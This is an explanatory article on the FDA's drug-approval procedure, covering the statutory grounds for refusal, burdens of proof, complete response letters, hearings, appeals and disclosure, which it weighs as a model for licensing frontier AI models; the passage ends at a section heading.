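# The FDA's drug-approval procedure as a model for AI oversight: grounds for refusal, written reasons and appeals

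## What is the FDA's approval procedure, and why is it proposed for AI?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. Section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (the drug statute) prohibits anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval for it is in effect. The power to approve drugs formally belongs to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the FDA exercises it on the Secretary's behalf.

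In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this kind of arrangement "approval regulation". The government requires a minimum of experiments on a product and bases its licensing decision wholly or partly on them. Several writers have proposed approval regulation for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

The drug statute also binds the FDA, which may refuse an application only on grounds the statute lists. The agency must give the company notice, reasons and an opportunity for a hearing, and the company can challenge a refusal in federal court.

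### One application, from the first trial to the last appeal

A company that has tested a compound on animals must apply to the FDA before it gives the compound to people. This first application, the investigational new drug application, contains the animal data, manufacturing information and plans for the human studies. The FDA then has 30 days to respond. Under the drug statute, the trial may begin after that unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays or stops the trial. The agency must give the basis for a hold in writing. Holds are rare, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to this stage; more often the agency sends comments on how to improve the study.

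Trials normally run in three phases. The guide gives these approximate figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | several months | 70% |
| 2 | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Together the phases take from about two years to more than six. At these rates, of 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, about 23 reach Phase 3 and six or seven get past it. Most candidates therefore drop out before the FDA receives an application to sell them.

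If a drug gets through testing, the company asks for permission to sell it by submitting a new drug application. The application contains the results of every study, including those from abroad, as well as manufacturing data and the proposed labelling. According to the FDA's outline of the process, the agency has 60 days to decide whether to file the application, which means to accept it for review, and it can refuse to file an incomplete one.

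After filing, a team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and other specialists divides up the material, and each member writes an evaluation. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data, and they check the factories. If a drug raises unusual questions, the FDA may consult an advisory committee of outside experts, whose advice it can reject. A project manager then gathers the evaluations and inspection reports into an "action package", the term used in *Step 4*, the FDA's guide to the review stage. The team recommends whether to approve the drug, and a senior official decides.

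Under the drug statute, the FDA has 180 days from filing either to approve an application or to offer the company a hearing on whether it can be approved, though the two sides may agree on a longer period. In practice the FDA works toward separate time goals, which it has accepted since 1992 in return for fees from drug companies. According to one FDA account, the goal is to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months of receipt, with a six-month goal for priority drugs. The agency's current guide likewise gives six to ten months. For a drug whose active ingredient is new, however, the count now starts at the 60-day filing date, according to *What to Expect During the NDA Review Process*, a guide to the 2022 fee law by the consultancy ProPharma. The goal for such a drug is therefore about a year from submission, or eight months if it has priority.

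At the end of its review, the FDA either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter explaining why it will not approve the application in its present form. The reason may be an unexpected side effect, weak evidence that the drug works, or problems at the factory. John Jenkins, then director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said it was often a combination. The company can meet with officials to discuss the defects. It can then correct them and resubmit, withdraw the application, or ask for a hearing. According to Guide to Biotech Startup's *FDA Takes Action*, a handbook for founders, the FDA usually takes two months to review a minor resubmission and six months to review one that includes, for example, new clinical studies.

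The process is longer if a company contests the FDA's decision instead of resubmitting its application. The FDA must issue a notice of opportunity for a hearing, the formal announcement that it proposes to refuse the application. The agency may then hold a formal evidentiary hearing, which is similar to a trial. If the FDA then issues an order refusing approval, the company has 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals.

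### What happens when the FDA does nothing

The rule that a drug needs a positive approval dates from 1962. Before 1938 a company needed no permission to sell a drug, since the federal law of 1906 covered only adulterated and mislabelled drugs already on the market. In 1937 a Tennessee firm sold a children's medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, in an untested solvent chemically related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children, and according to the FDA's own history, the outcry carried the stalled drug bill through Congress in 1938.

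The resulting 1938 Act required companies to submit evidence that a drug was safe before selling it, but an application took effect unless the FDA intervened in time. According to the FDA's history office, the agency had two months to approve, reject or ask for more data, and a failure to act would in theory have meant automatic approval. Lawyers call such a rule deemed approval.

In practice, officials had ways to keep applications from taking effect when time ran out. Smith, chief of the FDA's New Drug Branch, reported on the system's first 18 years in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs*, a 1956 article. Companies had submitted 10,350 applications, and 7,365 had taken effect. Of the rest, about 1,800 were incomplete, and companies had withdrawn some 500, usually after the FDA objected that the evidence did not show the drug to be safe. About 600 more were for products that were not legally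 new drugs, and 100 were pending. These groups make up nearly all of the remainder, so there can have been few, if any, formal refusals. Reviewers apparently kept drugs off the market by finding gaps in the application or by raising objections until the company withdrew it. Smith's figures do not show how many of the 7,365 took effect only because time ran out.

Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings had already raised doubts about whether many drugs worked when thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad. Congress then passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which replaced the old default with today's ban on selling a drug without approval and gave the FDA 180 days to act instead of about 60. The amendments also required companies to prove that a drug works, whereas the 1938 Act had covered only safety.

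Under the new wording, if the FDA does not decide within 180 days, the drug stays off the market and the company has to press for a decision. Under the 1938 rule, a slow or overworked agency exposed the public to drugs that nobody had properly checked, whereas since 1962 delays have kept companies from selling, and patients from using, drugs that may be good.

It is hard to tell from the number of approvals how much the reversal alone changed. The FDA approved 155 applications in 1961 and 67 in 1963, but yearly approvals had been falling since 1956, when there were 346, and the same law also introduced the requirement to prove effectiveness.

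US drug law keeps the older default for human trials. A supervised experiment on a limited number of people may go ahead if the FDA stays silent for 30 days, but the drug may not go on general sale without the agency's approval. The drafter of an AI law would also have to decide whether silence counts as permission, and could likewise set one default for testing and another for release.

### Final action, the record and two kinds of review

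In US administrative law, a company can ordinarily sue only over an agency's final action, meaning a decision that ends the agency's deliberation and settles what the company may or may not do. A reviewer's critical memorandum does not qualify, because a superior may overrule it. The drug statute likewise allows an appeal from an order refusing or withdrawing approval. A complete response letter is not such an order, because it leaves the application open and the company can still win approval by answering it.

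The judges then review the administrative record, which is the material on which the agency based its decision. In a drug case, that includes the company's data, the reviewers' evaluations and anything presented at a hearing. The FDA files the record with the court, which does not hold a trial. A company normally cannot raise an objection on appeal that it did not raise with the agency. If the company has important new evidence and had good reason for not producing it earlier, the court can order the agency to hear it before the court rules.

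Judges review the FDA's factual findings and its reasoning under separate standards. Suppose the FDA finds that a drug damages the liver because one trial pointed that way, although a second trial found no harm. Under substantial-evidence review, a court asks whether the record could reasonably support that finding. If it could, the drug statute makes the finding conclusive, even if the judges would have trusted the second trial. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice. If the FDA didn't mention the second trial, its decision could fail this test, even where the same conclusion would have survived with a proper explanation.

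The drug statute uses "substantial evidence" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Substantial evidence of effectiveness is the proof a company must provide that its drug works, and it has to come from adequate and well-controlled investigations. Substantial-evidence review is a fairly lenient test of the agency's fact-finding.

The drug statute's provision on appeals lets a court affirm the FDA's order or set it aside, but it does not let judges approve a drug themselves. A company that wins in court therefore still needs the FDA's approval.

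### The idea of an "FDA for AI"

In a 2017 paper called *An FDA for Algorithms*, Andrew Tutt argued that complex drugs resemble black-box algorithms, whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and that the crises the FDA has faced resemble those that dangerous algorithms could cause. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities. That same year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Safe Before Sale*, which draws lessons from the FDA's oversight for regulators of foundation models, the broadly trained models that many AI products are built on.

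Three longer treatments appeared in 2024. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency, but finds that the FDA's methods carry over best to particular applications of AI. Carpenter and Ezell examine where approval regulation fits frontier models badly, beginning with the difficulty of defining the product. Salvador's *Certified Safe* sets out a full licensing scheme, with a permit before training and a certificate before release. It opens with the history of the FDA, but the scheme is based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

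Much of the appeal of the FDA's procedure is that it requires approval before sale. The AI Now Institute observes that a drug company cannot sell its product without satisfying the FDA, whereas a large technology firm can treat a fine as a cost of business. The Institute also argues that companies study their drugs in depth because approval depends on the results, and it expects that similar demands would make AI developers document their own products. *Certified Safe* adds that training the most capable models costs so much that a regulator would have only a few to examine. Opponents of licensing, including Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, expect it to cause technological stagnation and make the United States lose its lead.

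Most of this debate concerns whether governments should license AI models, and at what stage. A law that lets an official refuse approval must also specify the grounds for refusal, what explanation the developer can demand, how long the decision may take and who can overturn it. Those questions became pressing in 2026, when the US government restricted AI models. For drugs, section 505 answers the first question with a closed list of grounds.

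## On what grounds may the FDA refuse a drug?

Two subsections of section 505 of the drug statute (21 U.S.C. § 355) control refusals. Under subsection (c), the FDA must approve an application if it finds that none of the seven grounds for refusal in subsection (d) applies. Otherwise it must offer the company a hearing on whether the drug is approvable. Under subsection (d), if the FDA finds, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing, that any of the grounds applies, it "shall issue an order refusing to approve the application".

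The FDA must therefore approve a drug if no listed ground for refusal applies, even if officials think the drug is unnecessary or the timing inconvenient. If a ground does apply, the FDA must refuse the drug, even if officials sympathize with patients. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court described the statute as directing the FDA to refuse any drug that lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness.

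### The seven grounds

The table lists the grounds for refusal in the statute's order, with an invented example of each. The last column shows which side loses, under the statute's wording, if the evidence on that ground is inconclusive.

| Ground for refusal | Invented example | Who loses if the point stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not test safety adequately by all reasonably applicable methods | No one tested the drug's effect on the heart, though a standard test exists | The company |
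| The test results show that the drug is unsafe, or do not show that it is safe | Several patients suffered liver damage, and the data cannot rule out the drug as the cause | The company |
| Manufacturing methods, facilities or controls are inadequate to preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity | Tablets from one factory vary in strength | The FDA |
| The FDA has too little information to determine whether the drug is safe | Trials lasted three months, but patients would take the drug for life | The company |
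| There is no substantial evidence of effectiveness | The only trial had no comparison group | The company |
| The application lacks the required patent information | The company left out a patent's expiry date | Rarely in doubt |
| The labelling is false or misleading in any particular | The leaflet omits a known side effect | The FDA |

The three safety grounds overlap, but they cover different failures. Today the FDA could refuse Elixir Sulfanilamide solely because its solvent was untested. It can also refuse a drug that has been through every feasible test if the results are bad or ambiguous. The ground of insufficient information covers much of what remains, such as a trial too short to reveal harm that develops slowly. When the FDA applies this ground or judges effectiveness, it may use any information it has, including foreign reports or studies of a similar drug that the company left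 out of its application.

Congress used the approval procedure to collect patent information, so the patent ground is unrelated to whether a drug is safe or effective. The FDA publishes the patent details, and companies that later rely on the same studies have to address those patents in their own applications.

The sentence that requires the FDA to approve a drug after a hearing mentions only the first six grounds for refusal, which leaves out misleading labelling. This looks like a drafting slip, because subsection (c) permits approval only if none of the grounds applies.

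Labelling also affects the other grounds, because the FDA judges safety and effectiveness under the conditions of use that the proposed labelling describes. A drug that is too toxic for people with a mild illness may be acceptable for people with a fatal one. A company that expects a refusal can sometimes propose labelling with a smaller group of patients, a lower dose or a stronger warning.

### Who has to prove what

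The FDA may refuse a drug if the test results "do not show that such drug is safe", or if substantial evidence of effectiveness is lacking. The company therefore bears the burden of proof on both questions, and the FDA can refuse approval when the evidence is uncertain, without proving that the drug is dangerous or ineffective.

The wording on manufacturing and labelling instead requires the FDA to find that the factory's methods are inadequate, or that the label is false or misleading, so an unresolved doubt should favour the company. In practice the difference is smaller than it looks, because every application must fully describe the manufacturing methods, facilities and controls, and a company that leaves gaps in the description gives the FDA a reason to find its manufacturing inadequate.

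Once a drug is on sale, the FDA bears more of the burden of proof. It can withdraw an approval if clinical experience or scientific data show that the drug is unsafe. It can also do so because the drug has not been shown to be safe, or because substantial evidence of effectiveness is lacking, but only if it has new evidence or information to consider alongside the old. An AI law could likewise require developers to prove safety before release and require officials to produce new evidence or information before they recall a model.

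### Adequate and well-controlled investigations

The drug statute defines substantial evidence of effectiveness as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, by qualified experts. Such experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from that evidence that the drug will have the effect the company claims, though not every expert has to be convinced. Doctors' impressions and patients' testimonials are not enough, however many there are, because the evidence must come from such investigations.

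Section 314.126 of the FDA's regulations describes what makes a study adequate and well controlled. Above all, the study needs a valid comparison, because many patients get better without treatment. Researchers may compare the drug with a placebo, no treatment, another dose, an established treatment or, in some cases, the records of earlier patients. They must select people who have the disease, assign them to groups in a way that limits bias (usually at random), and guard against bias among participants, observers and analysts. They must also measure the response reliably and analyze the results soundly.

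A dispute over a jet lag drug shows how much these requirements can matter. In 2018 Vanda Pharmaceuticals applied to sell tasimelteon, which the FDA had already approved for a rare sleep disorder, as a treatment for jet lag. Judge Garcia (2025) recounted the history in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington. Vanda relied mainly on three trials. Each showed a statistically significant improvement on its main measure, which concerned how quickly people fell asleep or how well they slept in the first two-thirds of the night. Researchers assessed their sleep from brain activity. For next-day effects, Vanda relied on people's own ratings of how sleepy or alert they felt.

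The FDA refused the application. It defined jet lag, using the standard international classification of sleep disorders, as disturbed sleep together with impaired functioning the next day. The agency held that Vanda had not measured that impairment, because feeling sleepy is different from functioning badly. It also objected that Vanda had not fixed in advance how it would analyse some of its secondary results. A company that chooses its analysis after seeing the data can pick a comparison that came out well by chance.

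The court accepted the FDA's definition of jet lag. It also let the agency disregard Vanda's request for a narrower approval, for insomnia linked to jet lag, because Vanda made the request only after receiving a complete response letter. But the court set aside the FDA's refusal to hold a hearing, without deciding whether tasimelteon works. Vanda's experts had cited studies to show that self-rated sleepiness tracks next-day functioning, and the agency had dismissed their testimony as assumption. The ruling leaves the FDA considerable freedom to define effectiveness, but less freedom to dismiss detailed evidence that a drug meets the definition.

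### One trial or two

The statute refers to "investigations" in the plural, which was usually interpreted to mean that a company needed two trials. In 1997 Congress added that one adequate and well-controlled trial with confirmatory evidence could be enough if the FDA determines that together they establish effectiveness. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* describes the later policy, from 1998 FDA guidance on when a single trial might be enough to drafts in 2019 and 2023 that explained this option in more detail.

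Approvals based on a single trial became common well before the FDA announced any change in its default. BioPharma Dive reports that in 2020 more than half of 49 new medicines reached the market with one pivotal trial, meaning a trial that provides the main evidence for approval. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) reviewed all novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one.

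In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, and Martin Makary, then the agency's commissioner, announced that one pivotal trial would be the default for approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), they argued that researchers now understand much better how drugs act in the body. Confirmatory evidence could therefore come from laboratory work on a drug's mechanism, animal models, other drugs of the same class or the drug's own effect on a related disease. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. The FDA could still demand a second trial, for example if a drug had a vague mechanism or the first trial had a weakness.

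Their article also gives the statistical case for two trials. If a company tests a substance that does nothing, a single trial will wrongly show a benefit about 250 times in 10,000, or 2.5% of the time. Two independent trials will both wrongly show a benefit about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025). Prasad and Makary reply that this protection matters most when companies test inert substances and have no other way to check them, which they think companies rarely do today.

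The protection a second trial gives therefore depends on how many ineffective drugs reach this stage. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 candidates work and 700 do not, and that a trial detects a working drug nine times in ten. After one trial, 270 working drugs and about 17 or 18 ineffective ones would pass. That is a success rate of 29%, within the FDA's range of 25–30% for Phase 3, and about one in 16 of the drugs that passed would be ineffective. If every drug had to succeed twice, 243 working drugs and, on average, fewer than one ineffective drug would pass. A second trial would remove nearly all the mistakes, but patients would lose 27 useful drugs, and the trial would take more time and money. The example exaggerates the danger of relying on one trial, because it ignores confirmatory evidence, and real drugs also drop out of Phase 3 for other reasons. Still, the FDA's figures make it hard to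 assume that nearly every drug in late trials works.

The announcement may never have become FDA policy. Former senior officials who spoke to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, raised concerns about how the two men had developed and announced it. Both men left the agency within months. In June 2026 the FDA issued a revised draft of its guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), marked as non-binding and "not for implementation". The draft treats one trial with confirmatory evidence as a routine route to approval, but according to Mondaq it does not expressly make that the default. Soon afterwards the acting commissioner wrote in a letter that the agency listed its policies and interpretations of statutes in its guidance database, and that an earlier article by Prasad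 and Makary had not communicated FDA policy.

Lawyers differ over how much the draft would change. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* suggests that it could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify a demand for a second trial. According to the earlier Mondaq article, the draft would probably mostly formalise flexibility that the FDA's review divisions already exercised, but standards may vary more from one division to another. Congress has not changed the statutory definition since 1997, and the FDA has relied on it for both an expectation of two trials and an announced default of one.

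### What the list leaves out, and what it leaves to judgement

The FDA cannot refuse a drug because it will cost too much or because doctors already have enough similar drugs, since neither is among the seven grounds for refusal. A company has to show that its drug has the effect it claims, but that effect need not be greater than an existing treatment's. The company's politics, size and reputation with officials are not grounds for refusal either.

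The listed grounds still leave officials a great deal to decide. Subsection (d) does not define "safe", and almost any effective drug harms some of the people who take it. The FDA must therefore judge whether the benefits justify the harms for the patients described on the label. A cancer drug that causes severe nausea and infections may pass that test, while a headache tablet with the same side effects would not. Congress told the agency to weigh benefits against risks using a structured framework, so that its reasoning would be more consistent and easier to communicate. But under the statute the framework does not change the criteria for approval, and there is no formula for how many cases of liver damage a given benefit justifies.

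This room for judgement makes it hard to tell whether a forbidden consideration has influenced a decision. An official who disliked a company could not give that as a reason for refusal, but might judge its trials more strictly. RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* reports growing concern about outside influence on FDA decisions, along with research suggesting that such influence is hard to measure. A closed list of grounds lets the company argue in court about whether one of them applies, but it cannot by itself guarantee that officials apply the list impartially.

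The statute gives companies some protection against standards that change partway through testing. Before a pivotal trial, a company can ask to meet the FDA and agree on the trial's design and size, and the FDA must put any agreement in writing. Once testing has begun, the FDA can change the terms only if the company consents in writing, or if the director of the reviewing division decides in writing that a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging safety or effectiveness, has since been discovered. The same rules cover vaccines and other biological products. Because the FDA accepts the trial's design and size before anyone knows the results, it and the company have less to dispute later.

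### The longer list in the regulations

The FDA's regulation on refusals, section 314.125, adds to the seven statutory grounds. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, carried a version it had checked in August 2026, which repeats the grounds on safety information, effectiveness and misleading labelling. Under the added grounds, the FDA may refuse an application if it contains an untrue statement of a material fact, if the label breaks the detailed rules on drug labelling, or if the company has left out required data on how the body absorbs the drug. The FDA may also refuse because of a defect it named when it refused to file the application.

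Even with these added grounds, the statute still limits the FDA's discretion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Refusal to approve an application* (2012), the FDA offers a hearing on whether grounds for denial exist under section 505(d). Most of the added grounds also make a broad statutory standard more specific. For example, without absorption data, the FDA may be unable to tell whether a dose is safe. As Garcia recounts, the Supreme Court held in *Weinberger* that an agency may make statutory standards more specific by regulation and turn away applicants who plainly fail to meet them.

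The drug statute lists untrue statements in an application as a ground for withdrawing an approval but not for refusing one. The FDA's regulation adds them to the grounds for refusal, so the agency does not have to approve a drug and then begin withdrawing the approval. The regulation also lets the FDA consider the company's conduct, but only so far as that conduct affects the application.

### Stopping a drug before the decision

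The grounds in subsection (d) apply to the final decision on an application. The FDA can also stop a drug earlier, under rules that give the company less protection.

Under section 505(i), the FDA may impose a clinical hold on a trial at any time if it determines that the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the participants. It must consider the investigators' qualifications, the trial's design, what is known about the drug, and the participants' health. The statute also lets the agency add grounds by regulation. FDA rules allow a hold if the investigators are unqualified or if there is too little information to assess the risk. In Phases 2 and 3, they also allow one if the trial's design clearly cannot meet its objectives.

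The 30-day default for trials favours the company at first. But if the FDA places a hold on a trial because it has too little information, the company has to supply more, much as it would at the approval stage. If the company asks in writing for the hold to be lifted and includes supporting information, the agency must answer within 30 days and give its reasons. For holds, Section 505 does not offer the formal hearing that precedes a refusal of approval, and its appeals provision does not cover them.

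A refusal to file comes later, after the company has submitted its application. It is meant to spare reviewers from working on an application that is too incomplete to judge, and it keeps the 180-day statutory review period from starting. A company that disagrees can ask for an informal conference and then insist that the FDA file the application over protest. The agency must then review it, though the company may be reluctant to proceed when the reviewers have already called its application deficient.

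In February 2026 the FDA refused to file Moderna's application for an mRNA influenza vaccine. The case did not arise under section 505, because the FDA licenses vaccines under the Public Health Service Act, which requires them to be safe, pure and potent. But the FDA's stated reason used the language of drug law. *FDA refuses to review Moderna’s influenza vaccine application* (S K, 2026) reports that the letter's only objection was that Moderna had compared its vaccine with a licensed standard-dose one. The FDA said that this comparison did not reflect the best available standard of care, and that the study was therefore not "adequate and well-controlled".

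Moderna had tested the vaccine in more than 40,000 adults aged 50 and over, and found it 26.6% more effective than the standard-dose vaccine. CBS News' *Moderna says FDA will now review its new flu vaccine* reports that Prasad, who signed the letter, faulted the trial for not comparing the vaccine with a brand specifically recommended for people aged 65 and over. The objection had some force for that older group, though Moderna also had separate data showing that its vaccine produced stronger antibody responses at that age than a high-dose vaccine did. The objection was much weaker for people aged 50 to 64. Moderna replied that the FDA's guidance did not require such a comparison, and that the agency had earlier signed off on its trial plans, according to BioSpace's *Moderna’s flu shot crosses FDA finish line, bouncing back from regulatory roadblock*.

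The FDA reversed itself about two weeks after the letter. At an urgent meeting, Moderna revised its application to ask for full approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for those aged 65 and over. Accelerated approval lets a product go on sale on earlier or less direct evidence while the company runs a study to confirm the benefit, which Moderna agreed to do in older adults. The FDA said its discussions with the company had led to "a revised regulatory approach". CIDRAP's *The FDA refused to review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence*, an opinion article, attributed the reversal to mounting pressure from scientists and industry. Both accounts may be right, since Moderna did make a concession.

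An advisory committee unanimously supported the vaccine in June, and the FDA approved it in August, after Prasad and Makary had left. KSL's *US FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna* reports that the approval rested on the trial of more than 40,000 adults. So within six months the FDA declined to review an application because of its main trial and then relied on that trial to approve the vaccine. This is good evidence that the application had been complete enough to review, but weaker evidence that the original criticism was wrong, because the FDA still wanted more data on older people.

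By refusing to file the application, the officials in effect judged the quality of the evidence, which is normally left to the full review. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Refuse-to-File Letter for mRNA-based Vaccine BLA* (2026), a law firm's commentary, said the case pointed to possible unexpected involvement by FDA leaders and criticised the lack of transparency about how the agency uses such refusals. Because Moderna chose to publish its letter, outsiders could compare the stated reason with the trial. If an AI law listed grounds for refusing a model but let officials decline to review an application for any defect they saw in the developer's tests, they too could judge the evidence before a full review.

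Officials can also discourage an application before the company submits it. The biotechnology company uniQure tested its gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, by comparing patients in its trial with people outside it. Under Makary and Prasad, the FDA would not consider an application until uniQure ran a new trial in which some participants underwent sham surgery. BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies* reports that under Prasad's successor, Karim Mikhail, the agency decided the existing data were sufficient for review. UniQure submitted its application in September 2026.

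## What must the FDA explain when it refuses, and to whom?

When the FDA turns down a drug, it sends the company a letter describing the problems in detail. Until 2025 the public could normally read that letter only if the FDA later approved the drug. Separate legal rules govern what the agency must tell the applicant and what it must, may or must not publish.

### Reasons for the company

Under 5 U.S.C. § 555(e), part of the Administrative Procedure Act, almost every federal agency that denies a written application must promptly notify the applicant and briefly state its grounds. The agency may omit the grounds if the denial is self-explanatory or merely affirms an earlier one. A single paragraph could satisfy this rule. The rule covers only denials of requests, so it would not help a developer ordered to take a released AI model off the market. An AI law that permits such orders would need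 its own duty to give reasons.

The FDA's regulations require much more. Section 314.110 governs the complete response letter and appears in *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* on eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules. The FDA must review all the data in the application before it sends the letter. The letter must describe all the specific deficiencies the FDA has identified and name any later amendments it has not yet read. When possible, the FDA also recommends what the company could do to win approval.

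The duty to list every known deficiency keeps officials from raising one objection, waiting for the company to fix it, and then raising another they already knew about. As an exception, the regulation lets the FDA send the letter without inspecting the factories or reviewing the proposed labelling if it decides that the data cannot support approval. This spares the agency work on a drug that may never reach the market, but the company may spend years on a new trial before learning that its factory is also inadequate.

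Before 2008 the FDA sorted its letters into "approvable" and "not approvable". *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug; Complete Response Letter* (Federal Register, 2008) replaced both with the complete response letter. A company now receives the same kind of letter whether it has to correct some paperwork or run another large trial, so outsiders can infer little about the drug's prospects from knowing only that the company received one.

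Under the same regulations, reviewers must make every reasonable effort to tell the company promptly about easily correctable defects, especially in manufacturing, so that it can fix them during the review. For drugs with new active ingredients and major new uses, the FDA also offers a meeting after about 90 days to discuss the defects it has found. Major scientific objections usually come in the letter, because managers have to consider the whole application first.

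### One letter, point by point

ApiJect Systems received a complete response letter on July 21, 2026, for its application to sell a glycopyrrolate injection as an additional treatment for adults with peptic ulcers. dpa-AFX's *Back To The Drawing Board* (2026) summarises the FDA's objections, which concerned human factors testing, device quality, and the product's labelling and name.

Human factors testing checks whether people can use a product correctly. ApiJect's tests had found an error in selecting a needle, and one error and one difficulty involving needles stored in the carton. The FDA also asked for complete clinical study data, case reports, a safety summary and English translations of any foreign labelling. It paused its review of the labelling until the company resolved the other issues, and pointed the company to labelling guidance. The proposed brand name was conditionally acceptable,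 but ApiJect had to resubmit it. The company had a year to respond.

The deficiencies the FDA cited in rejecting the ulcer drug concerned the needles, the device and the paperwork. The FDA also wanted more clinical data, and might find a problem with the drug in it. A doctor or investor who knew these details would judge the setback differently from someone who heard only about the rejection, who might assume that the drug did not work or was dangerous. Another company developing a similar device could use the details to test its needles and packaging earlier.

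A company that receives a detailed letter may still be refused again. Elevar Therapeutics received its third letter for a two-drug liver cancer treatment in July 2026. According to dpa-AFX, the first, in 2024, cited manufacturing deficiencies and inspections that the FDA had not completed because of travel restrictions. The second asked for more information unrelated to safety or efficacy, and the third cited problems found in an inspection of a manufacturing site. The FDA has to disclose the deficiencies it knows about, but later inspections can reveal others.

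### What the hearing notice adds

A company that wants a formal refusal instead of a complete response letter must ask for an opportunity for a hearing. Under section 314.110, the FDA then has 60 days, or another period both sides agree on, to either approve the drug or refuse it and issue a notice of opportunity for a hearing.

The notice need not contain more scientific detail than the letter. Section 314.200 of the FDA's regulations requires the agency to state its reasons and the proposed grounds for its order, but lets it summarise the underlying information in general terms. The notice's legal effect matters more, because the notice ties the refusal to the grounds in section 505(d), which the company can then dispute.

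The FDA also publishes the notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A company that insists on a formal refusal must therefore accept a public statement of the FDA's reasons. If it resubmits or withdraws its application instead, the FDA never has to issue the notice.

### How often first applications fail

Leonard Sacks and other FDA scientists published the best-known figures on first-time approvals in the journal *JAMA* in 2014. They examined 302 first applications for drugs with new active ingredients, submitted from 2000 to 2012. The FDA approved 151, or half, on the first attempt. Another 71 were approved after the company resubmitted, with a median delay of 435 days, and 80 had not been approved by the end of the study.

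Among the 151 applications that failed in the first round, the scientists found 24 with uncertainty about the right dose, 20 whose trials measured something that did not adequately reflect a meaningful benefit to patients, and 20 in which the drug performed poorly against standard treatment. An application could have more than one of these defects.

| Type of deficiency | Drugs approved later (71) | Drugs never approved (80) |
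|---|---|---|
| Safety | 37 (52%) | 43 (54%) |
| Efficacy | 28 (39%) | 61 (76%) |

Safety problems were about equally common among drugs that were eventually approved and those that never were, but efficacy problems were nearly twice as common among the drugs never approved. New labelling or more data can sometimes resolve a safety concern, but a better application will not help a drug that does not work well enough. The figures predate the FDA's recent willingness to accept a single pivotal trial, so the failure rate may have changed.

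Manufacturing is more prominent in recent letters. The law firm Arnold & Porter reviewed 89 letters that the FDA released in September 2025 and reported in *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* (2025) that nearly all of them cited manufacturing or compliance deficiencies among the agency's concerns. Those deficiencies were not necessarily the main obstacle, because the FDA lists all the deficiencies it has found, large and small.

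### Published approvals and confidential refusals

When the FDA approves a drug, it must explain its decision to the public. Section 505(l) of the drug statute, 21 U.S.C. § 355(l), requires the agency to post the action package, the file of reviews behind the decision, on its website. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the FDA must do this within 30 days of approval. For other drugs, it must post the package once it has received three requests for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records.

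The package must include a summary review that notes critical issues and any disagreements with the company or within the review team, and explains how the agency resolved them. If a senior official disagrees with the summary, the package must also include that official's own review. Managers may not alter a reviewer's scientific review once it is final. The public can therefore find out that an FDA statistician opposed a drug and read why a superior approved it anyway. The FDA still removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

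Congress did not require a similar package when the FDA refuses a drug. The statute does make a company's safety and effectiveness data available on request, except in extraordinary circumstances, once nobody is working to get the drug approved. Also, with the same exception, the data become available once the FDA has found the drug not approvable and the company has exhausted its appeals. Neither condition applies while a company is preparing to resubmit its application.

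Under section 314.430 of the FDA's regulations, the agency may not reveal that an unapproved application exists unless someone has already disclosed it publicly. Even then, "no data or information contained in the application" is available before approval (Code of Federal Regulations, 2001). The commissioner may release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data so that the public can consider a specific pending issue, such as one before an advisory committee. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026), a report by the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, quotes the same bar on disclosure as still in force in December 2025.

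The case for confidentiality is that an application can reveal a company's trial designs, manufacturing problems and plans to competitors. Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) contrasts the FDA's practice with that of the European Medicines Agency, which nevertheless has to publish its reasons for rejecting a drug.

Secrecy about a refusal can also affect patients who already take the drug. A company may apply for a new use of a drug already on the market, and US doctors may prescribe it for that use even if the FDA refuses the application. Barbara Mintzes, a professor of pharmacy quoted by The Rheumatologist, said public access to the letters would be particularly helpful in such cases.

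### What companies told the public instead

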